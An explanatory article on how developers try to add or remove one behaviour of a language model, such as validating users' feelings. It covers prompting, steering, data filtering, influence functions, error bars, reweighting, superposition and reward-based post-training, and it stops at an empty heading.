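# Controlling targeted behaviour in large language models through training data and interpretability

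## What does it mean to control one behaviour of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Controlling one of its behaviours means adding, removing or weakening a single property of its outputs, called the target behaviour, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The property may concern safety, such as whether the model refuses dangerous requests, or style, such as how often it uses bold type. Developers try to control behaviour through training data, written instructions, and direct changes to the network's internal numbers. Some of these methods work much better than others.

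Suppose a model keeps telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, and its developer wants it to stop without becoming colder or less capable. Rosser and Lee used this habit as one of seven test behaviours in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. Commercial developers face similar requests. When OpenAI announced an update to ChatGPT in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), it conceded that the previous version could sound overbearing and said it had cut back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." In one example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The older model's answer begins with "you're not broken". The newer answer drops that line, but its first sentence still says the trouble is "not usually because there's something wrong with them".

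So the developer has to decide whether the target behaviour is a phrase or reassurance in general. Rosser and Lee settled this with a scoring rubric that a second language model applies to each answer. An answer gets +5 if it prominently says that the user's feelings are valid, +3 if it validates them in other words, 0 for neutral emotional engagement and −5 if it deals only with the facts of the situation. The bottom of that scale is close to the coldness the developer wanted to avoid, so a falling score alone does not show success. Validation is hard to separate from warmth. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes validating the user's feelings in its instructions for making an answer warmer.

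### From text to activations

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. The smaller version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has about seven billion of them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people design the training process, but the network learns its abilities in a form that people mostly do not understand. Developers therefore cannot remove a behaviour, such as talking about feelings, by deleting a line from the file of weights.

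The introductory post *Understanding LLMs* describes how a language model turns input into output. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers called a transformer. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms each token's list separately. As *Gears level mental models of transformer interpretability* describes, both parts read from a running list and add their results back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

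An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes inside a layer while processing a token. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 32 layers, and the list it updates from layer to layer holds 4,096 numbers. One can treat this list as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a line in that space along which a concept, such as sympathy, appears to vary. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from activations. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causes, so a probe that recognises validating answers may not identify what produces them.

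### How training produces a behaviour

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For next-token prediction, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many batches of text.

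Developers train language models in stages, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for its models. Pretraining, by far the largest, teaches the model to predict general text, using about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. Mid-training continues on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. This mixture already includes instructions with answers, and written-out reasoning. A further stage trains the model on long documents, 50 billion tokens for the smaller model, so that it can handle more text at once.

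Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. A common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo 3's assistant models go through all three stages in that order.

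*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes much of post-training as maximising one objective, the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal solution has a simple form.

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and one answer earns one more point of reward than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 2.7. The formula also includes the old probability, so the model's earlier tendencies still matter. The reward is a single number that combines many traits. If the answers people prefer happen to be soothing, soothing earns reward too, whether or not anyone intended it. The habit of validating feelings could therefore come from the example answers, the preference pairs, or something the model learned before post-training.

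### Where to intervene

The developer in the example has five places to act:

- **Data:** remove or rewrite training examples in which the assistant validates feelings, then train again.
- **Training signal:** keep the examples but change what they reward, for instance by subtracting a score for validation from the reward.
- **Activations:** add a steering vector, a direction associated with the behaviour, to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it.
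- **Weights:** change selected weights directly in the finished model.
- **Prompt:** tell the model, in the text that precedes the conversation, not to say that feelings are valid.

Prompting is the baseline that every other method should beat. A prompt is quick to write, needs neither training nor access to the weights, and can be undone at once. It also relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which post-training has already built. A method that requires retraining or access to the network's internals has to offer something more. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods and found that no form of activation steering changed the target behaviour more than prompting did without also doing more damage elsewhere. However, developers cannot precisely adjust the strength of an instruction, it must be present in every conversation, and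 anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave it out.

### Three tests

Efficacy is how much the target behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues measure it with a judge model that scores each answer 0 if the intended concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. For the feelings example, efficacy could be the fall in the average rubric score or in the share of answers that validate.

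A side effect is any change in the model other than the intended one. For each skill or trait they track, Yang and colleagues subtract the modified model's score from the unmodified model's score on the same prompts, so a positive number means damage. Their list includes fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. The developer in the example would have to add warmth. Side effects can also be beneficial. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* found that training for warmth also made models more sycophantic, so a less validating model might conceivably become more accurate. The developer would still need to know about that change.

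The remaining test is whether the change holds in new contexts and after further training. A model that stops validating feelings in short English test questions may still do so in Korean, or twenty messages into a conversation about a bereavement. To measure transfer between languages, Yang and colleagues divide a method's improvement in four other languages by its improvement in English, so a result of 1 means the effect carries over in full. Their measure of improvement combines the target concept with relevance and fluency, so a method can score badly even though the target behaviour carries over. Developers also often adapt a finished model to a new use by training it further. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), additional fine-tuning made the tested models substantially more harmful in every case, and a change of tone could wear off in the same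 way.

### Telling a real change from noise

Say the model validates feelings in 30% of its answers before an intervention and in 22% afterwards, with 100 test prompts in each condition. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for deciding whether such a drop means anything. The standard error of a percentage, its typical distance from the value that an unlimited supply of prompts would give, is √(p(1 − p)/n). That comes to 4.6 points for the 30% and 4.1 points for the 22%. For the difference between two independent results, one squares the two errors, adds them and takes the root:

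√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.22 × 0.78/100) ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 points

The 95% confidence interval for the measured drop of 8 points extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from a rise of 4 points to a fall of 20, so the drop may be noise. With 1,000 prompts per condition, the standard error would shrink to about 2.0 points, and a drop of 8 points would be clearly distinguishable from noise.

Using the same prompts before and after also helps, because some prompts elicit validation from any version of the model, and their influence partly cancels out. The gain depends on the correlation between the two sets of results, which the table assumes is 0.5 for the rows with the same prompts.

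| Prompts per condition | Standard error of the drop | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 100, different prompts | 6.2 points | −4.1 to 20.1 |
| 100, same prompts | 4.4 points | −0.6 to 16.6 |
| 1,000, different prompts | 2.0 points | 4.2 to 11.8 |
| 1,000, same prompts | 1.4 points | 5.3 to 10.7 |

Collecting several answers to each prompt can also make a test more precise without adding prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise from a model answering the same question differently each time. When Wang compared pairs of models, the second kind was usually larger, and averaging reduces it. On a coding test with 164 questions, comparing models on the same questions and averaging over repeated answers cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

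Ten paraphrases of one complaint carry less information than ten separate complaints, so using similar prompts makes an estimate less precise. Miller found that accounting for groups of similar prompts can triple the standard error. Published error bars are often too narrow in any case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

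Even a drop that is clearly real may have a different cause from the one being tested. If a developer deletes the 10% of training examples that look most responsible for a behaviour and retrains, the new model has not seen those examples, but it has also had less training. Either difference could reduce the behaviour. Rosser and Lee therefore also retrained after deleting the same number of examples at random. Only a larger drop than in this control is evidence that the selection worked. In one of their tests, half of 12,000 training examples gave risky financial advice, which made the model misbehave more widely. Deleting 6,000 examples at random lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to 13.9%. Yang and colleagues built a comparable control for steering by shuffling the examples before computing a direction, so that the direction had no systematic link to the concept.

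Retraining adds another source of chance, which no number of test prompts can remove. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, the number that determines such things as the order of the examples. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test, a range of 7.7 points, whereas the sampling error for a test of that size is about 3.4 points either way. Every difference between training recipes that they had spent weeks interpreting was smaller than that range. Other measures also vary with the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports a small model whose harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) reports that some methods for making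 models forget gave results covering nearly the whole possible range across five seeds.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per recipe, which was more than they could run. If validation varied as much between runs as their scores did, confirming the 8-point drop in the example would take about seven runs with the intervention and seven without, by the same formula.

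## Why can a simple classifier be corrected by changing its training data?

A simple classifier assigns labels using a fixed set of input features, such as the words in an email. Developers can often predict how changing its training data will affect its output, as with a spam filter that looks for a single word.

### A spam filter by counts

Suppose a spam filter is trained on 100 spam messages, 40 of which contain the word "invoice", and 100 legitimate messages, 5 of which do. Of the 45 messages with the word, 40 are spam, so the filter gives any new message containing it a probability of 40/45, or 0.89, of being spam. If the filter blocks everything above 0.5, it blocks real invoices that contain the word. To correct this, the developer adds 50 legitimate messages that contain "invoice". Now 95 training messages have the word, so the probability falls to 40/95, or 0.42, and the filter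 lets new messages with the word through. The probability for messages without the word stays at 60/155, or 0.39, because the added messages do not change those counts.

Real filters use many words. Suppose this one also looks for "payment", which appears in 30 of the spam messages and 10 of the original legitimate ones, and suppose all 50 added messages happen to contain it too. Naive Bayes, a standard method for such filters, starts with the ratio of spam to legitimate messages. For each word, it then multiplies by how common the word's presence or absence is in spam, divided by how common it is in legitimate mail. For a message with "payment" but not "invoice", the odds of spam before and after the change are:

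before: (100/100) × (0.30/0.10) × (0.60/0.95) ≈ 1.89, a probability of 0.65

after: (100/150) × (0.30/0.40) × (0.60/0.633) ≈ 0.47, a probability of 0.32

| Words in the message | Probability of spam before | Probability of spam after |
|---|---|---|
| "invoice" and "payment" | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| "invoice" only | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| "payment" only | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| neither | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Spam that mentions a payment but no invoice now gets through. Messages with neither word look more suspicious than before, because legitimate mail in the training data now contains "payment" more often than spam does. The developer can calculate both side effects from the counts before changing anything, and can also avoid them. If only 5 of the 50 added messages contain "payment", the same one in ten as among the original legitimate messages, every message without "invoice" keeps exactly its old probability.

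### One optimum

Logistic regression, another common simple classifier, fits the weights for all words together, whereas naive Bayes sets the factor for each word separately. It adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a constant, and converts the sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss. A change in one word's weight may alter the best weights for others, so the developer can no longer read the result off a table of counts.

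Training a simple classifier gives a predictable result because its loss is convex. If you draw a straight line between the losses at any two settings of the weights, the loss at settings in between never rises above that line. This means there are no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. Developers usually add a small penalty on the squared size of the weights, known as L2 regularisation or weight decay, which leaves exactly one lowest point. The finished classifier therefore depends on the data and the penalty, not on the random seed or the order of the examples. The scatter between seeds that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found in a language model does not arise, so if the classifier changes after retraining on altered data, the data caused the change.

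### Predicting the effect of one example

The influence function estimates how removing a training example would change a model, without retraining it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning, using the formula from the statisticians Cook and Weisberg.

Call the training examples z₁ to zₙ, the list of weights θ, and the loss on one example ℓ(z, θ). Training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ). To remove an example z, add a term ε ℓ(z, θ) to this average and set ε to −1/n, which cancels z's share. If Δ is the resulting shift in the weights, the slope of the new objective must be zero at the new optimum:

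∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. For a small shift, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was the old optimum. Ignoring products of ε and Δ, which are very small, leaves HΔ ≈ −ε ∇ℓ(z, θ̂). Putting in ε = −1/n and multiplying by the inverse of H gives the influence function:

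Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

The gradient of the loss on z points towards weights that fit z worse, and the weights can move that way once z is removed from the data. H⁻¹ makes this move, Δ, large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and small where it rises steeply. Multiplying Δ by the gradient of the loss on a test message predicts how removing z will change that loss, and a predicted rise means that z was helping the classifier with that message.

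The one-word filter is small enough to check the formula by hand. Logistic regression without a penalty reproduces the filter's counts, so the log-odds of spam for messages with "invoice" are ln(40/5), or 2.08. If one of the five legitimate messages with the word is removed, the gradient is 40/45 and n times the curvature is 45 × (40/45) × (5/45), so the formula predicts a rise of 0.20. The true rise is ln(40/4) − ln(40/5), or 0.22. For removing four of the five, the formula predicts a rise of 0.80, but the true rise is 1.61. For adding 50 legitimate messages with the word, it predicts a fall of 10, but the true fall is 2.4. The formula is accurate for small changes, and the developer wanted a large one, but a filter this small can be retrained in moments.

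Koh and Liang trained logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, then removed each of the 500 most influential examples in turn, retraining each time. The changes in loss on a test image closely matched those predicted from influence. They also flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails and used influence to choose which emails to check by hand. This repaired the spam filter with fewer checks than checking emails at random or starting with those that had the highest loss.

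They also used an influence function to trace a classifier's errors to its training data. The classifier predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital. Before training it, they removed from the data 20 children who had not returned, which left four children, three of whom had returned. The classifier then misjudged many children in the test data. Its weights did little to show why, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. The influence function did identify the four children, each of whom had 30 to 40 times as much influence on a wrong prediction as the next most influential patient.

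Influence estimates are less reliable for groups of examples than for single examples, even in logistic regression. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from several classifiers, including a spam filter with 3,294 word features and 4,137 messages. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the removal, and a simple rescaling of each example's influence corrected most of the error. Their *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) derives how the error grows in a simplified model. When features far outnumber the removed examples, doubling the number of features makes the error roughly 2.8 times as large, and doubling the amount of training data cuts it to about a quarter.

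### What makes the correction predictable

The spam filter meets five conditions:

- Its features are fixed. "Invoice" is the same feature before and after retraining, and new data can change only how much it counts.
- The label is the behaviour itself. The developer wants the filter to mark certain messages as legitimate, and every added example carries exactly that label.
- Training has one optimum, so the same data always produce the same filter.
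- New messages resemble the training data. The correction helps only if the invoices that arrive look like the ones the developer added.
- Retraining is cheap, so the developer can try a correction, measure it and try again.

Deep classifiers, which are many-layered neural networks that output a label, still meet the second condition, but they learn their own features and their loss is not convex. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers took two methods that work well for simple classifiers, reweighting and influence functions, and tested them on deep classifiers.

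### Reweighting that wears off

In a filter based on counts, giving a message a weight of 10 is the same as adding nine more copies of it. Developers often use such weights to make up for a rare class. In a neural network, the effect of weighting can disappear, as Byrd and Lipton found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings gave the same results as no weighting. For each weighting, they took the majority label from nine networks trained with different random seeds. On an average test image, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that differed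 only in their seed.

The effect of weighting examples fades because a large network can classify every training example correctly, and then no longer has to trade mistakes on one example against mistakes on another. The loss keeps falling as the network's weights grow, and never reaches a minimum. Earlier theory had shown that, in a linear classifier, the boundary between the classes then settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Its position depends on where those examples lie, not on how heavily each one counts. Logistic regression without a penalty behaves the same way whenever a straight boundary can separate the data, so depth alone is not the cause. L2 regularisation, which stops the weights from growing without limit, restored part of the effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal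 account of the fading.

Training often stops long before the effect of weighting the examples is gone. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, to recognise paraphrases. Its results under the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers usually stop after three or four. Deleting some examples of one class, instead of lowering their weight, had a lasting effect on the predictions. Changing which examples a deep classifier trains on is therefore a more dependable correction than changing their weights.

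### Influence estimates that miss

Choosing which examples to delete is harder. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of further training after removing an example. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier. With a small network on a dataset of iris flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, correlations were below 0.15. However, further training is a poor test of the estimates at that scale, because two more passes through the data with nothing removed changed the loss on one test image by 0.68.

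*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of depth or width. It also showed that rank correlation can mislead, because the correlation was about 0.85 both for estimates that matched retraining and for estimates that clearly did not. Still, accuracy also fell sharply in the paper's larger networks, so the decline looks real, though the iris results are weak evidence that depth or width causes it.

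Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had already offered an explanation. They divided the gap between estimates and retraining into five parts, three of which accounted for most of it:

- A network retrained from scratch can reach a different optimum from one that continues from its current weights.
- The calculation includes a term that keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
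- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining also changes the network in ways that have nothing to do with the missing example.

In logistic regression with L2 regularisation, all five parts were small. In neural networks, the estimates approximated how the trained network would change if it had to fit one example worse while keeping its other predictions and staying near its current weights, rather than how it would change if retrained from scratch. For a small network trained on digits, the estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the first kind of change and −0.55 with the second.

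The answer is still useful for finding mislabelled examples. But a developer who plans to delete data and train again needs to know what retraining would do, and the correlations with retraining results ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 across five types of network. The straight-line approximation behind the formula also became much less accurate as Bae and colleagues removed more examples. Researchers now use influence functions on many neural networks, including language models, but Rubinstein and Hopkins still see significant questions about their accuracy on these networks.

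### Freezing the features

One way to regain control is to keep the features fixed. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern. A normally trained network had an average accuracy of 98.1%, but only 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background.

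They then froze every layer except the last and retrained that one on a small set with equal numbers of each combination. This amounts to logistic regression on features the network has already learned, so the loss is convex again and retraining takes little compute. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%. On a task of recognising blond hair, where few of the blond people in the training data were men, accuracy for the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Retraining also lowered average accuracy by about four points on each task.

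The method works because the network had learned to recognise the birds, even though it relied on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on images in which the bird matched its background. It scored 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when the same kinds of birds were shown on plain grey.

Retraining the last layer helps mainly because the new data has a better balance of groups, much as the spam filter's correction came from the added messages. Some researchers had reported gains from retraining on data that seemed as unbalanced as the original, but Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement over ordinary training when the balance really was the same. Freezing the earlier layers also makes influence calculations practical, because H then covers only the last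 layer. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses these calculations to tune the weight of each example.

Reweighting becomes effective again too, provided the retrained layer cannot fit every example perfectly. The usual weight for a rare class is r, the size of the common class divided by that of the rare one. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too small when the layer has many features for the amount of data. Under simplified assumptions, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

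r + (r − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

where π is the rare class's share of the data and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the weight should be 7 instead of 4. Once δ exceeds 2π, here 0.4, no weight can make the error rates equal.

Retraining the last layer can only reweight features the network has already learned. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture more than people do, and Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make a network trained on ImageNet rely more on shape. When the two cues conflicted, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained on the altered images from the start classified by shape 81.4% of the time.

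## Why is the same correction less reliable in a transformer language model?

None of the five conditions that make a spam filter easy to correct fully holds for a transformer language model. The simplest to check is that retraining takes little compute. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without certain sentences to see what the models learned from them. Their experiments took 1,730 hours of processor time, with at most 5.6 billion tokens of text per model. Olmo 3's pretraining used about a thousand times as much text, so a developer cannot try one correction after another at that stage. Fine-tuning takes much less compute, but it starts from a model that already has features and habits from pretraining.

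### Training on tokens, judging whole answers

In the spam filter, the label on each added message was what the developer wanted to change, but a language model's training data has no such label. Suppose an SFT example answers a user whose father has died: "I'm so sorry. Your feelings are valid. You could start by calling the funeral home." Training raises the probability of every token in that answer. The same update teaches sympathy, validation, short sentences and practical advice about funerals, and deleting the example removes all of them.

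Users also write prompts that developers did not anticipate, and it is hard to tell where a trained habit will apply. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describe two tests without the usual chat formatting, in which the habit of avoiding dangerous content carried over but the habit of answering requests did not. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats, it continued the text as if it were part of a code file instead of writing one. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, it changed the subject every time.

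Even a simple behaviour like stating a fact may not depend on the examples that state it. Sindlinger and colleagues took facts their models had learned, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and removed every training sentence that named both halves of the fact. They also removed sentences that named only one half, unless that name was very common. For a model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some answers improved. For example, a model could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital once Warsaw was gone from the data, probably because a competing answer had disappeared.

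Grammar depended much more on direct examples than the facts did. Removing sentences containing words such as "anymore" in negative contexts reduced accuracy on 100 test pairs from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. So filtering can remove a behaviour that depends on a few recognisable sentence types. Validating feelings is probably more like the facts, because a model can learn it from many kinds of text.

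### Features that share directions

The spam filter's features are words that the developer chose. A transformer learns its own features, and it may store more of them than its activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the standard model, in which an activation h is a sum of directions w, each multiplied by the value f of its feature:

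h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A space of 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. If the model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of another, which is called interference.

Suppose the directions for validation and sympathy both have length 1 and overlap by 0.3, the cosine of the angle between them. In a later layer, the model's tendency to write "your feelings are valid" depends on how far the activation points along a readout vector. To weaken the habit, training shifts that vector by one unit against the validation direction. The readout then falls by 1 when only validation is active, but also by 0.3 when only sympathy is active. In the spam filter, side effects came from words that appeared together, which the developer could count, but no count of the training data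 reveals how much two directions overlap.

Sharing directions benefits the network when features are rarely active at the same time. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero can recover both almost perfectly, whereas any linear decoder misses at least half of the variation in each.

It is less certain how far this describes real language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks but called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Shi and colleagues add that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers must estimate them. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is weak evidence of the effect, because features at right angles to each other can produce the same pattern if they do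 not line up with individual neurons.

### Many models fit the same data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same way, because many pairs of numbers solve it.

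D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data. For example, a flaw in the data led one skin cancer classifier to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots, and any accurate model trained on those pictures would tend to do the same. Underspecification instead makes identically trained models fail in different ways. They varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In every area, models with equal scores on ordinary tests behaved differently on tests designed to resemble real use.

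If every validating answer in the training data follows a message from someone in distress, a model could learn to validate distressed people or to validate anyone who uses emotional words. Both rules fit the data and differ only in cases such as a novelist asking for help with a sad scene. Two retrained models could pass the developer's tests and still treat the novelist differently. Logistic regression with L2 regularisation avoids this problem because it has only one optimum. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that training can favour the better rule without losing accuracy, but developers first need a test that distinguishes the two rules.

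### Influence spread over many passages

The influence function from the previous section can help estimate which training examples contribute to a behaviour. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied it to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied this way had about 300 million. To make the calculation feasible, they used an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces the huge matrix H with smaller matrices for each layer.

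They measured influence on the log-probability of a whole answer. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a training passage would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely, and an influence of 0.1 means it would make the answer about 11% more likely. Influences above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for the eight answers they plotted for the largest model. If influences added up, it would take 69 passages with an influence of 0.1 to make an answer 1,000 times as likely.

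Influence was still very uneven. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. But most experiments covered at least 10 million passages, so the top 1% contained at least 100,000.

Influential passages also became harder to recognise as models grew. In one query, an assistant refused to trade a little harmlessness for more helpfulness and warned of "a race to the bottom". For the smallest model, the passage shown merely contained the same phrase (influence 0.68). For the largest model, the top passage discussed how to design an AI system's objectives (influence 0.13). Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of the same work, reports that English passages had more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of an answer in larger models. A developer who searched only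 for a particular phrase, or only in one language, would miss such passages.

These results describe models before post-training. Grosse and colleagues also searched only part of the training data, analysed only the MLP weights, and did not retrain models without the influential passages. Their estimates approximate the local change that Bae and colleagues identified.

### What attribution research has added

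Later research found problems with the estimates themselves. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. It attributes this to errors in approximating H, fine-tuning that had not converged, and the loose connection between changes in weights and changes in behaviour.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time when one document taught each fact, but when 50 documents did, only 45% of them appeared in its top 50. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%. A plain keyword search did well throughout because the invented names were easy to match.

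Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how methods score tokens. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

When p is 0.99, the factor 1 − p makes the gradient a hundredth the size of the one on the right. The token that states the fact may then contribute almost nothing, and averaging over the whole document reduces its contribution further. Using the gradient on the right and scoring only the strongest tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. Some influence that looks thinly spread may therefore be concentrated in a few tokens that the usual method fails to detect.

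Even with better scores, not all influential examples are direct. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model, 19% of the ten most influential sentences for a fact mentioned both halves of it, and 66% mentioned just one. They used small models and a single random seed, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models.

Even when influential examples can be found, deleting or reweighting them may not correct the behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters would decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but replacing the answers changed the behaviour consistently. Answers that declined made the models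 decline more often, and answers that attempted the question made them decline less. Rewriting these examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones, so the influence functions had found useful examples to change. The new answers show the target behaviour directly, as the spam filter's training examples did.

### Later training reweights what is already there

Post-training can strengthen a behaviour only if the model already produces it at least occasionally. The formula for reward-based training, described in words earlier, makes this precise. Bhalla and colleagues write it as

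π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete answer, r is its reward, and β is again the strength of the penalty. The starting model gives the answer with probability π₀, and the ideal trained model with probability π\*. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be divided by their total to add up to 1.

For two answers a and b to the same prompt, the total cancels out:

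π\*(a) / π\*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If a validating answer and a plain one earn equal reward, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. A kind of answer that starts with a probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage of about 13.8β to become as likely as all other answers combined. Bhalla and colleagues warn that using preference training to teach a trait that was too rare beforehand is almost certain to damage the model.

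Bhalla and colleagues break exp(r/β) into a product of scores, one for each rewarded trait, to show how a trait such as soothing can earn reward unintentionally. This assumes the traits are independent. The developer cannot tell from the reward alone which traits are in the product.

The formula describes an ideal endpoint, which real training may not reach, and SFT has a different objective. Researchers also disagree about whether later training adds anything new. Marks and colleagues cite work in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, but also work in which small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. "Mostly reweights" fairly describes how post-training changes style and character, but it is a poor description of everything post-training can do.

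### The persona account

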